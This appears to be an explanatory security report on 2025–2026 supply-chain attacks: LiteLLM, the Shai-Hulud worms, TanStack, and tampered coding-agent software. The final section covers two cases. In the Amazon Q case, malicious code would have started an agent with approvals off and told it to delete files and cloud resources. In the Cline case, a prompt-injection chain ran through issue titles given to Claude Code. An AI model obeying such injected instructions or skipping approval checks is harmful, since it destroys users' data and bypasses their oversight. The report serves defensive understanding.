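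FutureSearch says the damage was minimal and no user data leaked. Still, McMahon had to assume the attackers had his keys, since the malware could have sent them before the machine froze. FutureSearch has since moved the MCP server to a remote machine under its own control. Trend Micro's researchers believe the malware might have gone on stealing secrets unnoticed if its code had not contained the mistake.

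The attackers also tried to hide the warnings. Another researcher had opened a public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. About an hour later, someone using the hijacked account of LiteLLM's chief executive closed it. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments on the report were generic phrases, such as thanks for a helpful answer, posted by 123 accounts. Many of the accounts were years old and seemed to belong to real developers, whose login sessions TeamPCP had probably stolen. Whoever controlled the chief executive's account then made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several had names that suggested customers' production systems. TeamPCP therefore had much more access to LiteLLM than the PyPI publishing token alone would have given it.

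### How long were the packages available?

LiteLLM reported that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch put the figure at 46 minutes and said PyPI blocked downloads at 11:25. The security company Snyk reported roughly three hours, in an account republished by Red Sky Alliance.

The shorter figures conflict with FutureSearch's own records. McMahon's session shows a successful download of the malicious file at about 11:58, more than half an hour after the supposed block. PyPI counts 1 hour and 19 minutes from the upload to the first report. If the count starts with version 1.82.7, the first report came at 11:58, which matches the time of McMahon's email.

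PyPI's total of 2 hours and 32 minutes is therefore the most reliable figure, and it puts the block at about 13:11. Snyk's estimate is only slightly longer. Many later reports still repeated the 40-minute figure. Anyone who checked only installations from before 11:25 could have missed an infected machine. LiteLLM's advice was safer than relying on its headline figure, because it told users to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect.

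### What do the download counts show?

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in PyPI's download logs for its 46-minute window: 14,532 of version 1.82.7 and 32,464 of version 1.82.8. This is compatible with PyPI's count of more than 119,000 over the full exposure, which lasted more than three times as long.

LiteLLM's usual traffic gives an idea of how many downloads to expect. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports roughly 3 million downloads a day, which is about 2,100 a minute. PyPI uses a lower figure of about 1,700 a minute, based on 15 to 20 million installations a week.

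| Window | Assumed rate per minute | Expected downloads, all versions | Malicious downloads counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 minutes (FutureSearch) | 2,083 | 95,800 | 46,996 | 49% |
| 152 minutes (PyPI) | 2,083 | 316,700 | 119,000 | 38% |
| 152 minutes (PyPI) | 1,700 | 258,400 | 119,000 | 46% |

Malicious downloads made up about 40% to 50% of the expected total. PyPI gives a similar range and concludes that this share of installations was unpinned and took the latest version. The calculation assumes that traffic on 24 March was normal for that time of day, which is uncertain. Even at SOCRadar's rate of 3.4 million downloads a day, 40 minutes would give only about 94,000 downloads across all versions, not the hundreds of thousands of installations it suggests.

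Pinning probably explains most of the other half. A project set to use version 1.80.0 downloads that version again for every new build, which adds to LiteLLM's daily downloads without fetching anything malicious. A lock file records the exact version of every package in an application, so it has the same effect. FutureSearch noticed that downloads of safe versions came more often through uv, a package manager whose users often rely on lock files, while downloads of the malicious versions came mostly through pip.

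Caching is harder to account for. A machine that reuses a saved copy of LiteLLM doesn't appear in PyPI's logs, but it doesn't appear in the normal daily total either, so reuse alone cannot explain the missing half. Some companies download packages through an internal mirror, which may not pick up a new release right away, in which case their machines would have kept installing an older version during the attack. But a mirror can also download a malicious version once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

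The 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because one build system can download the same package many times in an hour and security researchers download malicious packages to study them. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as an environment in which the malware ran, but the logs record only that PyPI delivered the files.

FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. This share is much higher than the malicious share of downloads because the rules apply to fresh installs, while people with older lock files stay on the versions recorded there. The dependent packages included CrewAI and OpenHands, both used for building or running AI agents, so people could receive LiteLLM as a transitive dependency without knowing it. LiteLLM's official container image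 was unaffected because the company had pinned the packages inside it.

### Exposed organisations and confirmed victims

In August, CloudSEK (2026) announced that it had identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It later told The Hacker News that the 434,000 figure counts captured files and transfers of stolen data. One file corresponds roughly to one run of a build job, and a single pipeline can run thousands of times.

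Another security company, Hudson Rock, obtained a 153 GB archive with almost the same number of files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains. SOCRadar worked with a smaller set of 2,188 organisations, which is why some reports give the figure as "more than 2,100".

Most of the archive seems to have come from the Trivy attack, although these reports generally attribute it to the LiteLLM attack. SOCRadar checked when each organisation first appeared in the data. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. By the end of 23 March, before the attackers had tampered with LiteLLM on PyPI, 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95%) had appeared. The other 103 first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM releases. GitGuardian (2026) attributes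 all 2,488 organisations to "one 40-minute window", which is inconsistent with these dates.

Some organisations may have lost data through both attacks, so 103 is not a count of LiteLLM's victims. The archive consists mainly of files from build machines, so it may reveal little about laptops like McMahon's. Hudson Rock found many files with working passwords but no company name, email address or server name, so nobody can warn their owners.

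AI keys were a fairly small part of the stolen credentials. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, about 7% of its set, compared with Amazon cloud keys from 321 and private keys from 481. It also found tokens for publishing packages.

CloudSEK's list includes Nvidia, Cisco, Siemens and Volkswagen. A high-confidence match means that CloudSEK believes a stolen file came from the company's systems, not that the file contained a working password or that anyone used it. SOCRadar's table, for instance, lists 2,242 build runs for Volkswagen but no exposed secrets. SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence. CloudSEK wouldn't tell The Hacker News whether any company had disputed its inclusion.

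The evidence is stronger for a few victims. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to the compromise of a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud. The intruders took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Checkmarx confirmed that attackers had used its credentials. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Of the three, only Mercor named LiteLLM as the source.

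The theft has also had consequences beyond the first victims. Three days after the LiteLLM releases, TeamPCP compromised Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, and it later turned to self-spreading worms. LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, but it has acknowledged that attackers used the new system to publish another malicious version in October (LiteLLM, 2026). SOCRadar found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the March campaign, and reports that the security company Sophos has confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably keep using the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

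## How do worms spread through packages that carry valid signatures?

The worms that TeamPCP released after the LiteLLM attack use each victim's publishing rights to infect more packages. Since May 2026, many of the infected packages have also carried valid provenance attestations, so checking their signatures would not have revealed the infection. The attestations were valid because the malicious code ran inside the projects' own release workflows and used the same credentials as a genuine release.

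### How Shai-Hulud copies itself

Shai-Hulud first appeared in September 2025. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the worm steals an npm publishing token, lists every package it can publish with that token, adds its own code to each one and publishes the result.

Suppose a developer who maintains twelve small libraries installs an infected package. The worm finds the developer's npm token in a settings file, looks up the twelve libraries in the registry's public search, and publishes an infected update to each. Anyone who installs one of those updates also runs the worm. Most of these people maintain no packages, so the worm can only steal their credentials. But a few victims who do maintain packages are enough to keep it spreading.

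Build machines make the worm spread faster. They install transitive dependencies automatically and often hold publishing tokens, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, so the worm can move from project to project without anyone typing an install command.

CISA reported more than 500 infected packages in the September 2025 wave. Datadog counted nearly 800 in the November wave, and Wiz found more than 25,000 GitHub repositories that the worm had created to hold stolen data. According to Akamai, the versions from late 2025 could also erase a victim's files.

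In April 2026 the worm appeared in four packages from the business software company SAP. The security company StepSecurity found an identical loader, the small program that starts the main malware, in all four, and took this as conclusive evidence that the worm had spread by itself. The identical loaders show that the four infections had a common origin, but an attacker with a stolen token could also have uploaded the same file to each package by hand.

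The May 2026 wave began when a stranger proposed a change, whereas Akamai notes that every earlier wave started with a stolen credential.

### How attackers got into TanStack's release workflow

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. The most popular of these packages, react-router, had more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the day of the attack, explains how the attackers combined three weaknesses.

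The day before the attack, the attackers copied TanStack's router project into a new repository named "configuration", so that it would not stand out as a copy. They also added a malicious file under the name "claude", with an invented email address. TanStack points out that this had nothing to do with Anthropic's Claude.

On the morning of 11 May, the attackers proposed a change to the original project, supposedly to simplify a build step. TanStack's main tests needed a maintainer's approval to run a newcomer's code, and no maintainer gave it. But another workflow, which measured the size of the finished packages, ran on every proposed change without approval, and it downloaded and ran the attackers' code.

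Whoever wrote this workflow had recognised part of the danger and tried to limit the job to read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't apply to the cache because GitHub's build system saved cache files with a separate internal credential. The release workflow used the same cache. At 11:29, the attackers' code saved a poisoned 1.1 GB copy of the project's stored dependencies under the exact name the release workflow would use to retrieve them.

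Two minutes later, the attackers replaced their proposal with an empty one and closed it, but the poisoned files stayed in the cache. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that GitHub's audit log did not record the cache write, so a maintainer checking the log would have missed the most important step.

Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attackers' programs as part of the build.

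TanStack used trusted publishing, in which the workflow asks GitHub for an identity token that npm accepts as proof that a release comes from the right project. The attackers' program found this token in the memory of the process running the workflow and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The token was short-lived, but this didn't protect it because the malicious program was already on the machine when GitHub issued the token. The attackers had copied the memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited the script's author.

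The malicious code also broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and reported a failure. The packages appeared on npm anyway. Another accepted change had started a second run about a minute after the first, and that run loaded the same cache, so each package received two malicious versions.

The attackers never edited the instructions in TanStack's publishing workflow, but they ran their own programs inside it and took a credential from its memory. TanStack says that nobody stole its npm tokens and that the workflow "itself was not compromised", which makes the workflow sound safer than it was.

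An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases. It also could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let a project remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to wait for npm's staff, and it says this wait adds hours during which people can still install the malware. TanStack thinks it was lucky that the broken tests made the attack so noticeable, and that a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

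TanStack has acknowledged that it was careless, because GitHub had warned about this kind of workflow for years. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has removed the risky trigger and turned off the caches. GitHub restricted the shared cache about six weeks after the attack.

### What the attestations proved

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity called Mini Shai-Hulud the first documented npm worm to produce such packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026).

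To create an attestation, a build workflow presents its identity token to a signing service, which issues a certificate for that identity. The signed attestation links the package's fingerprint to a specific repository, workflow and saved version of the code. Any program that obtains the token can do the same. The attestations on the malicious packages therefore correctly showed that something inside a run of TanStack's release workflow had signed them.

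The signatures could not prove that the packages matched TanStack's source code. Each malicious package contained a file of about 2.3 MB that the attackers had added during the workflow run. Users could have found the extra file by rebuilding the package from that source code and comparing the results. They could also have looked up the workflow run and seen that it had failed and skipped its publishing step, but few people make either check before they install a package.

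The build was also less secure than its attestations indicated. Kurmi describes them as SLSA Build Level 3, the highest level in SLSA's scheme for build security. At that level, one build must not be able to plant false files in a cache that another build uses. That happened at TanStack, so the build did not meet the standard, even though the signatures were valid.

In August, the attackers who took over the keyv maintainer's account added malicious code directly to the project's main branch, the official copy of its source code, and released it through the normal workflow. SC Media reports that the resulting packages carried valid attestations. Rebuilding keyv from source would not have exposed the attack, because the source code was malicious too. The attestations correctly described where the packages came from, but a reader could easily take them as a sign that the packages were safe.

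A smaller attack in September affected an MCP server called dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, changed the release workflow to publish without supervision, and released a malicious version with a valid attestation. It remained the latest version for about 36 minutes. The malicious code ran when someone started the server; installing the package alone did not trigger it. CloudSEK, which investigated, found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation.

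CloudSEK also explained that a stolen GitHub account was enough because npm, under trusted publishing, accepts whatever the project's workflow releases. If a project requires no further approval, anyone who can change its main branch can also publish its packages. After it was attacked, TanStack similarly noted that nobody reviews individual releases once a project has set up trusted publishing.

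### Mistral AI, Guardrails AI and OpenAI

The May worm soon spread beyond TanStack. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that by 12 May, security companies had counted at least 169 infected packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI. Of these packages, 65 belonged to UiPath, which makes office automation software. VentureBeat gives a slightly later count of 172 packages and 403 versions. It also cites an estimate of 518 million affected downloads, but this is the packages' cumulative total and does not show how many people installed the malware.

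The infected packages included official libraries from Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models. In *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the company traces the problem to one developer's device and says its wider infrastructure was unaffected. Attackers published nine malicious versions of its npm packages and one of its Python package. The npm and Python releases were each available for roughly three hours.

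The malicious code in the npm versions could not run because they tried to start a file that was missing from the package. The Hacker News had reported earlier that these versions would download and run the same malware as the TanStack packages. Mistral AI's account is more reliable on this point because the company revised its advisory after examining the packages.

The malicious code in the Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. When a program on Linux imported the package, it downloaded a second program that searched the machine for credentials. Mistral AI warned users to check their lock files, caches and container images as well, since copies could remain there after PyPI removed the release.

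According to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), the campaign compromised two Python packages, one from Mistral AI and the other guardrails-ai, from Guardrails AI, whose software checks what language models produce. It is unclear whether the worm spread to PyPI automatically. Mistral AI blames an automated worm for the compromise of both its npm and PyPI packages, but the copying mechanism that TanStack describes works only on npm. Someone may have used stolen PyPI credentials by hand.

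OpenAI was affected because it used TanStack's packages. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware infected two employees' devices and gave the attackers access to some of the company's internal source code repositories. The attackers took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI hired an outside firm to help investigate and says it found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems, or had altered its software.

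The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm that a program comes from a particular company, so a thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name and does not say that anyone stole the certificates, but it replaced them as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

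OpenAI was already introducing a release delay, a rule that blocks package versions younger than a set age. It had sped up this work after the axios attack in March, but the two infected devices did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download, which is plausible because researchers identified the malicious versions within half an hour.

Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that also used TanStack, was hit the same day and later faced a ransom incident. Mandiant began investigating on 1 June and found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

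### Tensorlake and the limits of isolation

Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments. If an agent writes a harmful program, the isolation should keep that program away from the customer's machines. Developers connect to the service through a library they install from npm. On 8 October 2026, attackers released a malicious version of that library, 0.5.144.

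The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the attack did not affect Tensorlake's isolation. Developers install the library on their own computers, servers and build machines, which often hold cloud credentials and publishing tokens. The malware started from an install hook, so it could run before the developer sent any code to Tensorlake. A company could isolate all its agents' code and still lose its credentials through the package it used to set up that isolation. However, npm 12 would have blocked the hook by default.

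The attackers again used the project's own release process. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone added malicious files to the main branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. The release workflow published them about a day later.

Researchers detected the malicious package about 11 minutes after it appeared. The library averages about 12,000 downloads a week, so perhaps 13 people or programs would normally download it in that time. The actual number may have been higher because npm took longer to remove the package, and some downloads probably came from automated scanners. The detection was impressively fast, but scanners were watching npm for new releases. The first malicious files had been in Tensorlake's public repository for a day before that.

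The malware collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, along with settings and MCP files for Claude, Cursor and several other AI coding tools. It also added files to projects so that it would run again when someone opened those projects in Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the malware to ChainDrop, the campaign behind the keyv attack, and reports that this version of the worm can create provenance attestations for the packages it infects.

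To receive instructions, the malware looked up its operators' server address in a contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The operators could therefore move to a new server without releasing another version of the package. If the server was unavailable, the malware could upload the stolen data, encrypted, to a public GitHub repository.

### Why revoking a token can erase files

People normally revoke a leaked token immediately so that the thief can no longer use it. Since May 2026, Shai-Hulud has included a program that makes this risky. The program runs in the background on the infected machine and repeatedly checks whether GitHub still accepts the stolen token. According to Akamai, if the owner has revoked the token, the program immediately erases the owner's home folder, where most personal files and projects are stored.

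Tensorlake's malware contained a similar program, which researchers called a "hostage token" monitor. Cross (2026) writes in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that revoking the token first "will destroy data on infected hosts". The Hacker News is more cautious, explaining that the Windows version runs whatever commands the attackers have supplied, and that these probably erase files. That caution seems right, because the attackers could supply different commands to different victims, but someone with an infected laptop can't safely assume that the commands are harmless.

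This changes the order in which victims should clean up. The day after the TanStack attack, the usual advice was still to replace credentials first. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reported that Socket was telling developers to replace all their secrets immediately, starting with npm and GitHub tokens. According to VentureBeat, Wiz concluded from its analysis that people should isolate the infected machine before revoking anything. Mistral AI also told people to clean the machine before replacing its secrets.

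Waiting is also risky, because the thief can keep using the token to steal code or publish more infected packages. For a laptop, the safest compromise is probably to shut it down at once and then revoke the tokens from a different, clean device. While the laptop is off, the monitor can't check the token or delete anything, and the owner can copy the files from the disk without starting the infected system. Disconnecting the laptop from the internet is less reliable, since some version of the monitor might treat a failed connection as a revoked token. The owner might also reconnect the laptop later without removing the monitor, which could then erase the files.

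Many build machines are temporary and contain nothing the project cannot recreate. For those, it makes more sense to revoke the tokens immediately, since the publishing rights are worth much more than the files. GitHub introduced a self-service tool in June 2026 that makes it quicker to revoke credentials during an incident. In a large company, though, the security team may revoke an employee's tokens before the employee knows the laptop is infected, and the monitor would react in the same way.

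## What happens when the coding agent's own software is replaced?

In three cases between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers reached a coding agent's users directly rather than through a compromised library. They altered the agent's own software, or the extension through which developers use it, and users received the altered version as an official release. All three tools could already read files and run commands, but the attackers made surprisingly little use of the language models behind them.

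### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant, available as a command-line agent or through an extension for Visual Studio Code. On 17 July 2025, when the extension had nearly a million installations, AWS published version 1.84.0 of it without noticing that a stranger had added code.

AWS later explained in a security bulletin that the project's build settings had exposed a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used this token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The automated release process then included that code in the next version, which AWS published under its own name.

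The added code would have started the command-line agent with written instructions and its approval prompts switched off. (Later malware has tried the same method on agents it finds already installed.) The instructions were to delete the user's files, then use any AWS accounts set up on the machine to delete servers, stored data and other cloud resources. An ordinary destructive program needs code for each of these steps, but this attacker described the goal in English and left the agent to work out what was there and how to delete it.

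According to AWS, a syntax error stopped the code from running, and the incident did not affect any customer's resources. The person who claimed responsibility reportedly said that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose AWS's poor security. Outsiders cannot verify that claim. Even without the error, the attack required the victim to have the command-line agent as well as the extension, and the model might have refused to wipe the machine.

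AWS revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Its bulletin came out on 23 July, six days after the malicious release.

### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in an editor or from the command line. In December 2025 the project set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue (a bug report or a request) and wrote a first reply. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude Code's instructions, and Claude Code could run commands on the build machine.

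Adnan Khan, a security researcher, realised that an issue's title could contain a prompt injection, and he published the full attack chain on 9 February 2026. The title could get the agent to install a package the attacker controlled, and the package's install hook would run the attacker's code. The issue workflow had no publishing credentials to steal, but it shared a cache with the workflow that released Cline's nightly builds. The attacker's code could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the older files, then save poisoned ones in their place. The next nightly release would load them and expose the tokens for npm and two extension marketplaces. Those tokens could also publish Cline's normal releases.

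Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, not on Cline itself. He says he reported the problem on 1 January and heard nothing useful for more than five weeks. After he published his findings, Cline removed the workflow within about an hour. It also tried to replace its credentials but revoked the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working.

Eight days later, on 17 February, someone used an npm token to publish cline@2.3.0, an unauthorised version of the command-line program. It remained available for about eight hours, during which npm recorded roughly 4,000 downloads. The editor extension was not involved.

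The only change in the new version was an install hook that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages for its user. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so a malware scanner was unlikely to flag it. But installing OpenClaw does not start it, and the hook gave the attacker no way to send it instructions. The attacker may have wanted to make a point or planned a second step that never happened.

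How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan believes that someone found his test code in a public repository and used it against Cline, which would explain the theft. Cline's own account establishes only that an unauthorised person used a working npm token to publish one version. The attack on TanStack three months later used the same kind of cache poisoning, but it started with a proposed code change and involved no language model.

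### The Claude Code extension, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for just over 11 hours, from 2:27 to 13:35 Pacific time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copies used the extension's real identifier, so they did not appear as a separate product. Cursor first warned only about the Windows and macOS builds of version 2.1.313, and later added those of 2.1.312.

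Many victims probably did nothing to install the malicious version. Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the settings (anoni.net community, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026).

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company. The attackers had put their code at the start of the extension's main file, so it ran as soon as the editor loaded that file, before the extension's normal startup and without anyone opening Claude Code. The rest of the file looked like the genuine extension, so Claude Code presumably kept working as usual.

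The malware first sent the attackers the machine's name, operating system and public internet address, along with the user's name, working folder and Git email address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold keys, tokens or passwords. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start. The attackers could tell from the names alone which machines had, say, an Amazon cloud key and were worth investigating further.

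Next, the malware tried to give the attackers a way to log in. It added their SSH key to the list of keys that the user's account accepts. Since a laptop on a home or office network usually can't receive connections from the internet, the malware also opened a reverse tunnel, which is an outgoing connection to the attackers' server through which they could connect back. The tunnel stayed open after the user closed the editor, and if it failed, the malware tried again about once a minute. The malware also set itself to restart after a reboot.

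Microsoft published its own analysis on 30 October. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, Microsoft also found the added key, the reverse tunnel and the startup mechanism. Phorion also saw code for Linux, although Cursor lists only Windows and macOS as affected. The attackers may have written one program for all three systems and replaced only the Windows and macOS builds.

### Why the remote login failed on most machines

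The tunnel was useful only if the SSH service was running on the victim's machine. The service is normally off on Macs and Windows PCs, and Cursor pointed out that turning it on requires administrator rights, which an extension rarely has.

TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains that the attackers had also made mistakes. On a Mac, the malware checked whether remote login was on and would try to enable it only if the output contained the word "Off". But the check required administrator rights, so the system returned an error message without that word, and the malware skipped the step. On Windows, the malware tried to install an SSH service through a Unix shell that a standard Windows installation does not include.

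Neither mistake protected people who already had SSH turned on, as some developers do to reach their machines remotely. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, warned that the attackers' key would also start to work if a Mac's owner turned on remote login later.

The attack failed largely because of the method the attackers chose. Their code already had the developer's permissions and could have copied credentials without any remote login, as the LiteLLM malware did in March. TecnoAndroid suggests that the attackers planned to log in and collect the credentials by hand. A simpler program that copied the files immediately would have done far more damage in those 11 hours.

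Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received the extension. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) explains that this figure counts possible deliveries, not confirmed infections. The number of machines the attackers could log in to would be smaller still, but it cannot be estimated from Cursor's figure.

Anthropic released a clean version, 2.1.314, several hours after the malicious one appeared. Neither updating nor uninstalling the extension cleans an infected machine, because the malware's separate scripts and the attackers' key remain. Phorion advised victims to search their SSH records for logins that appear to come from the machine itself, as connections through the tunnel do. Cursor told them to isolate the machine, consider rebuilding it, and use a different, trusted device to replace any credentials the machine could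 reach.

### Early mistakes about the source

Phorion initially said it had found the malicious extension on Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Microsoft's licence terms bar other companies' editors from its marketplace, so Cursor, Windsurf and several similar editors rely on Open VSX. An infected copy there could have reached users of all of them. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed the report on 30 October, and Phorion corrected it the same day. Cursor later investigated and also cleared Open VSX. Cursor gets most of its extensions from Open VSX but delivers them from its own cache, which makes the mistake understandable.

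An independent researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". A member of Anthropic's technical staff replied on X that the attackers had not breached the company's systems or its employees' laptops. He wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had not built or published. Anthropic told Microsoft the same thing, and Microsoft found no malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm. These assurances came from Anthropic itself, but two weeks later Cursor traced the attack to a supplier and to Cursor's own systems, which supports them.

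### From an AI supplier to the marketplace

Cursor published the cause on 13 November. It had used Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses, and had given Fireworks an access key to a shared storage area. Inc. Russia reports that the incident at Fireworks began on 23 October with a security problem at a cloud provider that hosted some of its machines. Attackers entered Fireworks' development systems the next day. Fireworks noticed them the same day, but customer data had already leaked.

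Cursor's key could only read files, but the storage area contained records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of those records included unmasked API credentials.

Storing session records is risky because they can contain anything the agent read or printed. For example, a developer might ask an agent why a program can't connect to its database. When the agent opens the settings file to check the address, it also reads the database password, which becomes part of the record even if the developer never typed it into the chat.

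With the credentials from these records, the attackers got into several online services that Cursor used. According to Le Monde Informatique, they reached archived source code, customer support messages, summaries of conversations with agents, and credentials that customers had sent to the support team. Cursor says the theft exposed the session records of fewer than 0.05% of its users and the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

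Cursor detected the intruders, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew to be exposed. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that by then the attackers had another credential that let them publish extensions. Aqua Security and Cline had made a similar mistake earlier in the year.

On 29 October the attackers used that credential to put the altered files directly into the cache from which Cursor serves extensions. If the companies' dates are right, this was six days after the trouble at Fireworks' cloud provider began. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November, three days after it took down the extension. Cursor says the attackers did not reach its production systems or the editor's updates.

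The cache also explains why the malicious version appeared to come from Anthropic's official marketplace account, as Phorion's chief technology officer had reported. That report suggested that someone had stolen the account, but an attacker who can change files in the cache does not need to sign in as Anthropic. The marketplace kept showing Anthropic's name next to a file that Anthropic had never seen. Sharma said that checking the publisher's name does not help in such a case.

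The Fireworks breach hit other companies besides Cursor. Uber began notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their personal data, and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said the breach had affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. The attackers had access to much more than one extension, and may have seen the marketplace as a useful extra.

### Marketplaces and automatic updates

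In earlier marketplace attacks, users had at least some chance to notice a problem. In 2025 a developer who used Cursor installed a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, and lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes how the security company Kaspersky traced the theft. The fake copied the real extension's description and logo, and it ranked fourth in search results on the Open VSX marketplace, while the real one ranked eighth. Kaspersky thinks the fake may have ranked higher because it was updated more recently. After Open VSX removed it, another copy appeared under a developer name that replaced a lowercase "l" with a capital "I", which looks identical in Cursor's font.

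A code editor can recommend an extension that doesn't exist in the marketplace it uses. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity inherited a list of recommended extensions from Visual Studio Code, but some were available only in Microsoft's marketplace. These editors use Open VSX instead, where anyone could have registered the missing names. In 2025, Koi, which sells protection against malicious extensions, registered six of them and uploaded empty placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed these, even though Koi had stated in the descriptions that they did nothing.

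Koi reported the problem to all three companies in November 2025. Cursor fixed it within about a week. Google closed the report twice before accepting it and finished its fix on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never replied. Koi has a commercial interest in making marketplaces look dangerous, but the installation count is persuasive because the placeholders had no features, icon or reputation to attract anyone.

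A careful person could have avoided the fake Solidity extension or the placeholders by checking the publisher, the reviews or the description. Those checks would not have helped with the Claude Code extension, because all its visible details were genuine. Automatic updates also removed the point at which a user might have checked.

Automatic updates also have a security benefit. In June 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw in its editor extensions that could let an attacker read any file on the user's machine. According to GitLab's database of security advisories, Claude Code updates itself and its extensions automatically, so most users would have received the fix without needing to know about the flaw. A developer who turned off updates to avoid the October attack would have to install such fixes by hand.

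### Did the attackers use the agents?

Agents can run commands, read secrets and call outside services on their own, which is why Thoughtworks argues that a single compromised AI tool can be very dangerous. But these attackers mostly relied on the ordinary rights of any program the user installs. The attackers' code in the Claude Code extension never prompted Claude, so it would have worked just as well in an extension that changes the editor's colours.

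Of the three attackers, only the Amazon Q attacker tried to give an agent orders on victims' machines, and the attempt failed. The altered version of Cline put a second agent on people's machines but gave it no instructions. If Khan is right about how the Cline token leaked, the attacker did use an agent's ability to run commands, but that agent was answering issues on a build machine and was separate from the copies of Cline that users had installed.

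The cases are more alike in how the altered software reached users. Each attacker needed only one credential or point of access to change what users received: a GitHub token for Amazon Q, an npm token for Cline, and the marketplace cache for Claude Code. No second person had to approve the release. Users already trusted the tool, so the malicious version had whatever access they had given the genuine one.

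An attacker who replaces an agent's software can also change the part that asks the user for permission. A coding agent might normally show each command and wait for a click, but an altered copy could skip that step or show a harmless command while running another. The Amazon Q code would have skipped it by starting the agent with approvals turned off. Approval prompts are a reasonable safeguard against a model's bad decisions, but they only work if the program displaying them is genuine.

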